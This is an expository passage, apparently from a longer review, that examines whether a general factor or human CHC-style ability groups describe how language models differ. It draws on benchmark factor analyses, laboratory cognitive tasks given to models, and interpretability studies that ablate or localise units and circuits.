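Kearns suspected that the general factor really measured model size, partly because the general factor Ilić and Gignac reported in 2024 was related to size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 openly available models from a public leaderboard, using 19 sets of questions that ranged from sarcasm to logical deduction. Scores on the sets had an average correlation of .64, which fell to .48 after subtracting what size alone would predict for each model. Size therefore explained some of the correlation, but among models of similar size, those that did better on one set still tended to do better on the others.

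Kearns then compared several factor models with five factors each. In an ordinary one, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines factor analysis with scaling laws for model size. It lets size influence each ability directly, and it stretches the scores near the bottom and top of the scale because performance tends to rise with size along an S-shaped curve. No factor was dominant in this model, and Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

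An intermediate version, with the stretched scores but without size, shows that this conclusion goes too far:

| Version | Largest factor | Second largest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72% | 16% |
| Stretched scores, size left out | 41% | 37% |
| Stretched scores, size included | 41% | 36% |

The dominant factor disappeared when Kearns stretched the scores, and adding size then changed almost nothing. The general tendency may still have been present, because the factors could correlate with one another, and two equally large factors that correlate highly can describe the same data as one general component, as in the example of the maths and verbal tests. In Kearns's principal component analyses of the raw scores, the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variance.

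Kearns also used the structured capabilities model to predict scores on sets of questions it had not seen. Its average error was lower than that of a method based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions.

One of the smaller factors may be related to serial depth. It appeared mainly in the largest models and loaded on a task about tracking shuffled objects, which is much like the cup problem. The leaderboard counted the letter a model gave the highest probability as its answer, so the models could not write out their working. This pattern fits the theory that a single pass limits how many dependent steps a model can take. But the factor also loaded on a task about finding a free slot in someone's day, which does not obviously need much depth. And larger models differ from smaller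 ones in more than their number of layers.

### Three factors, one or eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills and named with the help of two language models. The skills include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge, precision and graduate-level reasoning. Some combine tasks that look quite different. For example, faithful summarisation and maths both load on precision, perhaps because small errors spoil either.

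The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues left out some of the data. Leaving out 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no resemblance, and leaving out any one task rotated them by no more than 2.4 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. But the stability of the eight factors does not show that eight is the right number. Maimon and colleagues chose it using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and they say it is not the only correct level of detail.

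Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is .38, so it accounts for at most 14% of the variance between models on any task. The factors are uncorrelated by design, so a tendency to be good at everything has to be divided among them and can't appear as a correlation between them. The same data could therefore fit either eight skills or one dominant component.

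Newer models fitted this scheme less well. Maimon and colleagues extracted factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of later ones, but the error was three to four times as large as for the earlier models. They think the newer models have moved within the same set of skills, but the larger error could also mean that the skills now divide differently.

The number of factors depends heavily on the analyst's rule, so prediction is a better test. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it held on most of the academic benchmarks. Parallel analysis of the same data supported only one factor. With 96 configurations, a second dimension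 can be too weak to pass parallel analysis and still improve predictions.

Three factors gave better predictions than the single average with methods that add up weighted scores, but worse ones with methods based on decision trees. The tree methods were less accurate overall, so the first comparison deserves more weight. It suggests that models differ in more than one way, but that a model's average score captures most of the information in these benchmarks.

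### People and models in one table

A single score works much less well when the test-takers include people. Most people find the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. On a single scale, whoever ranks higher should do at least as well on every test, so these models would have to rank above most people to explain their science scores and below them to explain their puzzle scores.

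In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index to four abilities. They treated nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. They used the item response formula that fits Carroll's pitch test, with a weighted sum of four abilities in place of one:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Each θ is now one of the test-taker's four abilities, and each a is that ability's weight in the benchmark. c still stands for guessing and b for difficulty. The weights are all positive, so more of any ability always helps, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

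The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most purely on each:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions, research-level maths |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and general-knowledge tests |

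Two of these names recall Horn and Cattell's fluid and crystallised intelligence, but the resemblance depends partly on which test-takers the table includes. The "fluid intelligence" benchmarks are mostly easy for people and hard for models. An axis that separates people from models need not be important for separating one model from another.

The axes also depend on assumptions the researchers had to add. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis settled on two different sets of axes. The runs still disagreed after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything. They agreed on the axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new release of a model would probably improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups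 of people differently from the other six.

The legacy axis may reflect the history of testing more than any ability. Nobody had run its eight most typical benchmarks on a model released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested by then already scored around 90%. Human groups rank above the newest models on this axis, but the newest models' positions come from the researchers' assumptions rather than from scores on those tests. Running the old benchmarks on current models might shrink the axis or merge it with another.

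The evidence for more than one axis is much stronger than the evidence for these four in particular. On the researchers' measure of how well each version predicted unseen scores, four axes beat one by about 1,000 points, while the extra assumptions added only about 107. Some of the 1,000-point gain must come from the reversal between people and models, which a single axis cannot represent.

### Two readings of the general component

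The results give some support to applying g to machines. Scores on different tests correlate positively across AI models, as they do across people, a pattern called the positive manifold. The general component is larger in models than in people, and it remains large after researchers remove the effect of release date. Anyone who accepts g in people because of correlations alone has no obvious reason to reject it in models.

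Psychologists usually compare people of similar age, whereas Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to early reasoning models. A wide range of overall ability makes any general component larger, so this component's larger share does not make it a better example of g.

On the other reading, the component reflects how companies produce models. This explanation often includes common training data, but that cannot create differences by itself, so the models must also differ in how much they have learned. If most companies use similar text and methods but different amounts of computing power, their models will be at different points along much the same path, and the first component would measure how far along each model is. The quantization model, in which models learn the same skills in the same order, is one version of this idea.

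Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

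Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. The effect of instruction tuning in the 2023 study also supports the contingent world, because in a purely deep world training should not improve reasoning while making language modelling worse. Neither finding is decisive, because both concern small departures from the general pattern, and some skills could share a mechanism while others need separate training.

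Epoch AI suggests giving models an unusual test that cannot have been in their training data and seeing whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders do not know what the training data contained, so they cannot tell which tests qualify. Developers control a model's training more completely than psychologists have ever been able to control a person's education, so they could run a more direct experiment. They could train copies of one model further on a single kind of task, such as geometry, and measure whether unrelated skills improve.

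### Why models still seem uneven

People often see a model solve a hard science problem and then fail at a simple puzzle, even though a single component explains most of the variation between models. This is partly because the component leaves more unexplained than its share of the variance suggests. If it accounts for 75% of the variance on a benchmark, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation of √0.25, or half that of the scores. A model of average general ability could easily be half a standard deviation above average in coding and half below average in maths.

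These analyses also ignore how hard each test is, because putting every benchmark on a common scale removes the differences between their average scores. Suppose three models score 90, 93 and 96% on a science exam and 5, 8 and 11% on a set of puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one component accounts for all the variance, but that component doesn't reflect the 85-point gap between each model's exam and puzzle scores.

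A single ability could produce such results if the puzzles are much harder than the exam for models, even though they are easier for people. Calling that ability "general intelligence" would then be awkward, because the name leads people to expect that a system that can pass the exam can also solve the puzzles.

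## Whether human ability groups hold among models

Models' scores can have a large general component whether or not CHC's broad abilities apply to them. A profile of separate abilities is informative only if a model's score on one working-memory test predicts its scores on other working-memory tests better than it predicts, say, its vocabulary score. Researchers can test this by grouping the tests as they are grouped for humans and checking whether those groups fit the models' scores.

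### Four CHC abilities across 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, sorted 12 tests into four CHC abilities, three per ability. The abilities were fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge (maths), reading and writing, and domain knowledge in subjects such as law and health. Ilić and Gignac took the scores from a public leaderboard of 3,862 models and discarded near-copies until 591 remained.

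They expected a hierarchy like CHC's, with a general factor above the four abilities. The result made no sense. For two of the abilities, the variance left over once the general factor had explained its share was negative, which is impossible. Averaging the correlations they published shows what went wrong:

| | Reasoning | Maths | Reading | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | .55 | | | |
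| Maths | .58 | .67 | | |
| Reading | .71 | .63 | .91 | |
| Knowledge | .74 | .70 | .93 | .98 |

If the groups held, tests of the same ability (the diagonal) would correlate most strongly with one another. But the reasoning tests correlate less with one another than with the tests of any other ability. Corrected for the correlations within each group, as with the maths and verbal tests earlier, the correlation between reasoning and knowledge is .74 / √(.55 × .98), or about 1.01, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

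Some of the tests were short, the shortest having 29 questions, and short tests give noisy scores that correlate weakly with other scores. Ilić and Gignac assigned both HellaSwag and a set of school maths problems to fluid reasoning, but the two correlate only .58, while HellaSwag correlates .95 with one of the reading tests. This is the oddest result, and noise cannot explain it because HellaSwag and the maths set each have more than a thousand questions. A typical HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bath a reluctant dog and offers four ways for the scene to continue, which has little in common with a matrix puzzle. The choice of tests may therefore be partly at fault, and Ilić and Gignac say their reasoning tests were at best acceptable.

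A bifactor model did fit the scores. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the reading and knowledge tests shared one further factor. Reasoning and maths had no factor of their own. For a good fit, Ilić and Gignac also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. They made these choices after seeing the scores and did not check them on new AI models, so the good fit is weaker evidence than the failure of the structure they had predicted. The shared reading and knowledge factor may not differ from the human pattern, since the two abilities correlated .91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that they cite.

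Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because they had no spatial tests and because, on Gignac's definition, an intelligence test must use tasks that are new to the test-taker, and models may have seen similar questions in training. Gignac had argued earlier that the evidence favours "achievement", meaning learned expertise, over intelligence. The 2024 study leaves the question open because the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

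Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) repeated the exercise with 88 newer open models in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of LLMs have the same structure as that of humans?"), sorting 54 tasks into the same four abilities. The CHC grouping scored .46 on a common index of fit, far below the usual minimum of .90. A grouping that an algorithm derived from the scores themselves reached only .76. One likely reason for the poor fit is that the models could not solve many of the tasks at all, so their scores on those tasks did not differ.

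Han and colleagues then replaced 48 of the tasks with two averages, leaving eight scores. Three factors derived from the data now fitted well on one index but badly on another. These factors resembled CHC's domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. This is mildly encouraging for CHC, but Han and colleagues did not report how well the CHC grouping itself fitted the eight scores.

### Thirteen laboratory tasks

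Benchmarks are a poor test of human categories because their designers seldom had those categories in mind. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks that psychologists had designed to isolate particular abilities. The team, which also ran the test in which models tracked people's points, rewrote 13 laboratory tasks as text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from 23 families.

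| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits; spotting a letter that matches the one two or three places back (n-back); judging equations and then recalling letters |
| Cognitive control | Naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word (Stroop); reading the central arrow in a row; responding to one colour and not to another |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list; telling studied words from related ones; remembering who said what |
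| Social reasoning | Predicting where someone with a false belief will look; following beliefs about other people's beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence in an answer; betting on an answer |

The groups follow the research traditions the tasks came from, not CHC's broad abilities, although working memory appears in both. The test is therefore more relevant to human categories in general than to CHC. For comparison, Hou and colleagues used human results from the original studies of each task.

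### Predicting a family the analysis has not seen

If working memory is one of the ways in which models differ, a family that is unusually good at repeating digits for its general level should also be unusually good at n-back. Hou and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Set one family aside, such as all the Gemma models. Average the scores within each remaining family, so that large families do not dominate.
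2. Choose a task to predict, such as n-back. Summarise the other 12 tasks by their first principal component, and use the remaining families to work out how n-back scores depend on it. This is the baseline.
3. Add the group information, which is the average score on the other tasks in the same group, minus what the first component already predicts.
4. Predict the n-back scores of the family set aside, with and without the group information, and record both errors.
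5. Repeat for every task and every family.

The group information reduced the error from 1.563 to 1.515 (3.02%). When Hou and colleagues resampled the errors by model family, the 95% interval ran from a 5.85% increase in error to a 6.01% reduction. Predictions were poor with or without the group information, missing by about one and a half times the standard deviation of the families used for fitting. The gain depended on the two metacognition tasks and on one family, DeepSeek-R1.

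In a second check, Hou and colleagues compared the human grouping with arbitrary ones by trying all 600,600 ways to split the 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two. Of these, 14.62% (about 88,000) reduced the error by at least as much as the human grouping did. To meet the usual standard for statistical significance, the human grouping would have had to beat at least 95% of all the possible groupings.

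To check whether their tests could have detected human-like groups, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the tasks grouped about as strongly as they do in people. In 97 of them, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the correct one, so this comparison would usually have detected groups of that strength. The interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26 of the 100, so the fact that the real interval includes zero is almost no evidence against the groups. The real comparison with random groupings is fairly good evidence against groups as strong as the human ones, though weaker groups could still exist.

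Other groupings did no better. Grouping the tasks by the kind of response they require, such as recalling a sequence or choosing between labels, reduced the error by 4.63%, but the interval again included zero. A grouping derived from the correlations among the other families reduced it by 0.80%. The problem may therefore be less with human categories than with these tasks and models, since nobody has yet found a grouping that reliably reduces the error for them.

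### The same tasks in people

To compare the groups in people and models, researchers need data from people who took several of the tasks. In the sample that covers the most tasks, 345 people took five, two from working memory and three from cognitive control. Hou and colleagues took the average correlation between tasks in the same group and subtracted the average correlation between tasks in different groups. A positive result means the groups hold to some extent.

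The result was .158 for people and −.022 for models. Repeating digits correlated .317 with n-back in people but only .076 in models. The models' scores were highly reliable, so noise does not explain the low correlation. But the interval for the difference between people and models ran from −.102 to .371, so the groups may be no weaker in models than in people. With only 23 families, a difference of this size is hard to establish.

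Results from a second sample, of 409 people who took three tasks, were inconclusive because the human grouping was reliably stronger than the models' under two ways of scoring the false-memory task but not under a third. No sample of people had taken all 13 tasks, so nobody knows how much the five groups would help predict human scores in the same test.

### The same effect with different mistakes

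Models often show the effect that made a laboratory task famous. In the Stroop task, people are less accurate when a word such as "red" conflicts with the colour they have to name, and so are models. In n-back, both are more likely to report a false match on a lure, typically a letter that appeared recently but in the wrong position. The details show that the resemblance is partly superficial:

| | People | Models |
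|---|---|---|
| n-back: false matches on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 98% | 93% |
| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 93% | 56% |
| Nine digits repeated forwards | 33% | 75% |
| Three digits repeated backwards | 96% | 61% |
| Words recalled in the first round, out of 16 | 7.2 | 13.5 |

Many of the models could barely do the n-back task. The models reported matches on many letters that resembled nothing recent, and they hardly distinguished real matches from lures. A researcher who reported only that lures caused more errors would wrongly conclude that models and people have the same weakness.

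The digits and the word list both stayed in the models' input, so the models could copy nine digits forwards without memory, though reversing even three took some processing. On the word list, people recalled about one and a half more words each round, while the models started near the maximum score and got slightly worse. The word-list task measured copying in the models, which helps explain why their scores on it did not group with other tests of episodic memory.

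The metacognition tasks had a different problem. Hou and colleagues measured how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, a statistic for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored .714 and models .573. In a rerun of the 51 models that answered without reasoning first, the probabilities that the models gave to their chosen answers scored .763 in the 41 models with enough data. These probabilities therefore contained information about when the models were likely to be right that was missing from their confidence ratings.

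In one of the two metacognition tasks, which required betting, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B, for example, always bet low even though it was right 86.7% of the time. A constant bet scores exactly 0.5, so all 37 models had the same score. The metacognition group therefore had little chance of showing up in the correlations, whatever the models' abilities.

Some of these differences shrink in larger models. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra Stroop errors nearly disappeared, but the false matches in n-back did not. Three of the 54 models reasoned at length before answering, and only those three distinguished matches from lures better than people do. The study included no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and most leading models now reason before they answer. Its error rates are therefore weak evidence about the best current systems,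 and abilities might also group differently in them.

No people took the text versions of the tasks either, so some of the differences between people and models may come from replacing coloured ink with a written label or from removing the time pressure.

### A neuropsychological battery

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor behind ten benchmarks across 156 models, which Haznitrama and colleagues took as a sign that standard benchmarks largely measure the same thing. To measure more specific abilities, they adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models, including the closed models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The tests were Raven's matrices for fluid reasoning, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for mental flexibility, and a search for tokens hidden in boxes for spatial working memory.

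A model's average on the three tests correlated .86 with its average on 11 benchmarks, so the new battery mostly ranked the models as the benchmarks did. To see whether the individual tests measured anything more specific, Haznitrama and colleagues paired each with an outside benchmark that should require the same ability:

| Test | Outside benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices, as pictures | ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract visual puzzles | .87 | 6 |
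| Hidden tokens | Answering questions about a long text | .43 | 10 |
| Card sorting | Switching between tasks | .24 | 10 |

The first result fits the human categories. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with scores on another test of abstract reasoning but hardly at all with the benchmark average (.09). Qwen3-VL, an open model, solved about 49% of the picture puzzles and GPT-5 only 28%, while people in an earlier study averaged 81%.

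With only six models, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .2 to .99 by the usual formula. The observed correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, whose score on ARC-AGI 2 was about three times that of the next model. The published scores of the other five models give a correlation of about .65. The other two correlations in the table could easily be due to chance.

People and models again made different mistakes on the token search, in which a person opens boxes one at a time and has to remember which were empty. Eleven volunteers scored .90 out of 1 from memory and .98 when they could see a record of their moves, and they blamed most of their errors on forgetting. The models always had this record, but GPT-5 still scored only .63 on the harder picture version. Its score rose to .99 when the researchers added a description in words. GPT-5 mainly had trouble reading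 the pictures, so its low score on this "working memory" test doesn't indicate poor memory the way it would in a person.

Haznitrama and colleagues also ranked the versions of their tests by difficulty. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order was about as close to the human order as one volunteer's was to another's. For the other eight models, it was unrelated to the human order or tended to reverse it. If the order of difficulty becomes more like the human one as models get stronger, the human ability groups might fit them better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

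### A test that could settle the question

None of these studies shows that human ability groups are absent from models. Ilić and Gignac used poor tests of reasoning, Hou and colleagues used tasks that changed in nature when the materials stayed in view, and Haznitrama and colleagues tested too few models. But the studies do show that researchers can't assume the groups hold, and that those who report a "working memory" score have yet to show that it measures one ability in models.

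*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) outlines part of a better test, in which researchers would list the relations that CHC predicts and check them against benchmark scores. For instance, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with distinct abilities such as social intelligence. Requiring no correlation is too strict, because nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively in people, so the human groups would fail this requirement even in people. Kearns's looser standard avoids this problem by requiring only that tests of one ability correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities.

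A convincing study would start with at least three tests of each ability, in different formats. If every memory test required recall and every reasoning test were multiple choice, the researchers couldn't tell a factor for format from a factor for ability. They would also have to check that each test requires a model to use the intended ability. A memory test, for example, would have to remove the material from the model's input before asking about it. The researchers would have to drop tests that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails.

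The researchers would give identical versions to several hundred people and to models from as many separate families as possible, including closed models and reasoning models. Before looking at the scores, they would write down the human grouping and the alternatives, such as grouping by serial depth or by format. They would fit each grouping to the scores of some families and use it to predict the scores of families released later.

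Applying the same procedure to people would provide the missing baseline. Suppose that the human groups reduced prediction error by 10% for people left out of the analysis, and that the study was large enough to detect a 3% reduction among models. If the groups then did not improve prediction for models, CHC would be a poor description of how those models differ. If they helped about as much as in people, the critics' argument about unusual populations would be much weaker, at least for those tests. A rival grouping that predicted better would be a reason to replace the human one.

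The main obstacle is that there are few independent model families, because few companies train large models from scratch. A developer could create many more independent cases by training a few hundred small models on deliberately different mixtures of text, but someone would still have to repeat the test on large models before applying the result to them.

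## Whether the inside of a model divides along human ability lines

Test scores cannot show how a model works, for the same reason that factors found across a population are not mechanisms in one person's mind. But researchers can interfere with parts of a model, which they can rarely do with a person. The best evidence for separate abilities would be a component whose removal damages one ability and spares the others. Brain damage can have this effect in people. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) note in *The LLM Language Network* that people with damage confined to the brain's language areas have severe trouble with language but can largely still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking.

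If removing part of a model lowers its algebra score but not its spelling score, that part may do algebra, or algebra may be easier to disrupt. Researchers can rule out the second explanation if they also find a part whose removal lowers the spelling score but not the algebra score. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. Researchers also have to check that the damage is selective, because cutting a computer's power cable stops it from doing arithmetic even though no arithmetic happens in the cable.

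### Skills mapped onto blocks of weights

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for human skills in three versions of Llama 2, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They took 53 skills from the psychological literature, in four categories: memory (including attention and speed), executive function, language and social cognition. They then took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and used GPT-3.5 to label the skills each question required.

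For each dataset, they then deleted the weights that mattered least to it. They counted a module, which is one matrix of weights in one layer, as important for the dataset if many of its weights survived and the model's accuracy changed little. They linked skills to modules through the datasets:

link = sum over datasets of (questions that need the skill × importance of the module)

An algorithm grouped the skills that had similar links. The groups matched the four human categories about as well as random groups would. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 means a chance-level match and 1 means a perfect match, they scored between about −0.05 and 0.08.

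Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules and fine-tuned each group on datasets that required its skills. This raised accuracy no more than fine-tuning a random group of modules of the same size, even though it changed the weights more. Fine-tuning all the modules worked best. They conclude that the models' knowledge is spread widely rather than divided into specialised parts.

The study is weaker evidence against human categories than it seems. GPT-3.5 could choose skills that no written question requires, such as echoic memory, the brief memory for sounds. Two skills that it often listed together would also look alike whatever happened inside the model being studied. The "random" modules were not very random, because each was the same type as the chosen module it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the two sets should perform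 equally well even if both are specialised. A matrix also contains millions of weights, so two abilities could use different parts of it and this method would not detect the division.

### Searching for language, reasoning and social units

To find the brain's language areas, neuroscientists scan people as they read sentences and strings of made-up words, and look for regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues did the same with language models, using 240 of each. They looked at units, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next, picked the 1% that responded most selectively to sentences, and set those to zero.

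Every model shown in the study normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". When the researchers removed Mistral 7B's language units, it mostly repeated the word "fool". When they removed the same number of random units instead, it completed the sentence as usual. Across ten models, removing language units that made up just 0.125% of all units caused a large drop on three language benchmarks.

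They also looked for counterparts of two other brain networks. They compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the multiple-demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. To find the theory-of-mind network, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Removing the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and removing the social units in only four.

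The language result also did not show that a model keeps its other abilities when its language units are removed. In an article for the university EPFL (Peterse, 2025), Martin Schrimpf, who co-supervised the study, said that such a model could probably still do everything else, but that the team had not tested this. According to the study, the model cannot do any task presented in words because it no longer understands the input, so failing such a task would not show that it had lost the ability being tested.

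Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for reasoning and social units in larger models, with up to 90 billion parameters (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*). Removing the selected units hurt performance no more than removing random ones. On one maths benchmark, removing the least active units hurt performance most. On all three social benchmarks, removing the "maths" units hurt performance more than removing the "social" ones.

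The small size of the models therefore does not explain why the earlier results were inconsistent. The method is a more likely cause, since it selects units that are active during a task, and a unit can be active without affecting the answer. It also used only 20 stories to select the social units.

Another problem is that units are seldom at zero when a model runs normally, so setting them to zero may disrupt everything that follows. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the "language units" include outliers that a model cannot work without, with values up to 20 times larger than the rest. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so large values alone would not have put a unit on the list.

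### One circuit for unlike tasks

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to do a task, meaning the model's answers hardly change when researchers disrupt the rest. Early studies found circuits one task at a time. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked whether dissimilar tasks share circuits.

GPT-2 Medium was tested on two tasks. In one, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, Matthew. In the other, the text describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. Of the 32 most important attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, 25 (78%) served both tasks. In both tasks, the heads detect a repeated word, use it to choose among the options, and copy the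 choice. The repeated word is "Robert" in the first task, where it marks a name to avoid, and "pencil" in the second, where it marks the object to look up.

GPT-2 Medium got 49.6% of the colours right, and accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave like the name circuit. The model uses much the same routine for both tasks, though a psychologist might describe one as sentence comprehension and the other as memory. But Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one has essentially nothing in common with the name circuit.

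Later work has not settled how common reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the name circuit survived, with some extra connections, when the task was reworded, but it warns against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting. Its own experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and plain-language tasks. Both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared parts might weigh evidence or might only produce the answer.

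Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words. The other five required using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which box holds an apple. They took this distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which connects the form of language with the brain's language network but does not claim a one-to-one correspondence between that network and a language model.

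Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median was .15 between two form tasks and .11 between a form task and a non-form task. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 26% of their connections instead of 20%, a difference too small to suggest a separate language system. But a circuit for one form task could do other form tasks better than non-form tasks. Circuits may therefore do similar work through largely different connections.

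Grammar may rely more on shared mechanisms than those overlaps suggest. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of syntactic agreement depend on the same units (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*).

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

The strongest evidence for human-like divisions comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, each of which has its own network in the human brain. Every question had a slightly altered version with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

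(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect of the neuron on the answer

A neuron scores high only if it both responds to the change and influences the answer, which avoids the main weakness of the earlier method. The gradient method used to look for skill quanta is based on a similar idea, but here the researchers chose the tasks in advance.

For each task, the analysis used the top 0.1% of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% if they were in the same domain and 3.0% if they were in different domains. A clustering algorithm set to produce four groups of tasks came close to recovering the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of .78.

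They then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered for other tasks. While the model answered a question from another task, they set those neurons to the values they would have had on the altered version of that question. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
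|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The first three rows show the double dissociations that the earlier studies lacked. The social result was not statistically significant. In one example, a model with its language neurons switched off still correctly explained how heat ages a rubber band, but made grammatical mistakes. With its physical-reasoning neurons switched off, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

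Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 across them. The same-domain average makes the division look sharper than it is in most domains, because 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs are in formal reasoning. Giving the four domains equal weight reduces that average to about 19.

The size of the loss also depends on the type of interference. Values from the altered question push a model towards the wrong answer, which does more harm than disabling the neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, physical reasoning fell 14.9 points with the misleading values but only 1.8 when the researchers set the neurons to their average activity. The smaller loss still exceeded the 0.6 points lost elsewhere, but it means the model mostly worked without those neurons.

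The separation between domains is clearest among the most important neurons. Among the top 5% of neurons for each task, rather than the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Randomly chosen sets of that size would overlap by less than 3%. Much of this wider group therefore serves several domains.

Similar wording may explain part of the overlap within domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues checked for this with four measures of text similarity. Belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap after they controlled for any one of these measures, but the effect was much smaller with the measure based on whole sentences (.14) than with the other three (.38 to .47).

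The same analysis of GPT-2, a much weaker model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, found only a division between language and everything else. This suggests that the reasoning divisions depend on a model being able to do the reasoning tasks, although the difference could also arise because larger models represent the meaning of a text better.

These results are compatible with the reuse that Merullo and colleagues found. Han and colleagues left out attention heads, where Merullo and colleagues found the shared routine, and scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. A model could use separate neurons for different domains and still share attention heads across them. The study by Bhandari and colleagues does not rule out separate neurons either. In the larger models, the four domains mostly used different neurons within the same layers, a division that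 an analysis of whole matrices would miss.

### Brain networks and CHC abilities

Even if we accept the four domains, they do not match those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who separate mathematics from reasoning but group deduction with theory of mind. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and logic group together, separately from social reasoning. Asking for more than four groups might have separated arithmetic from logic, but social reasoning would still be separate from both.

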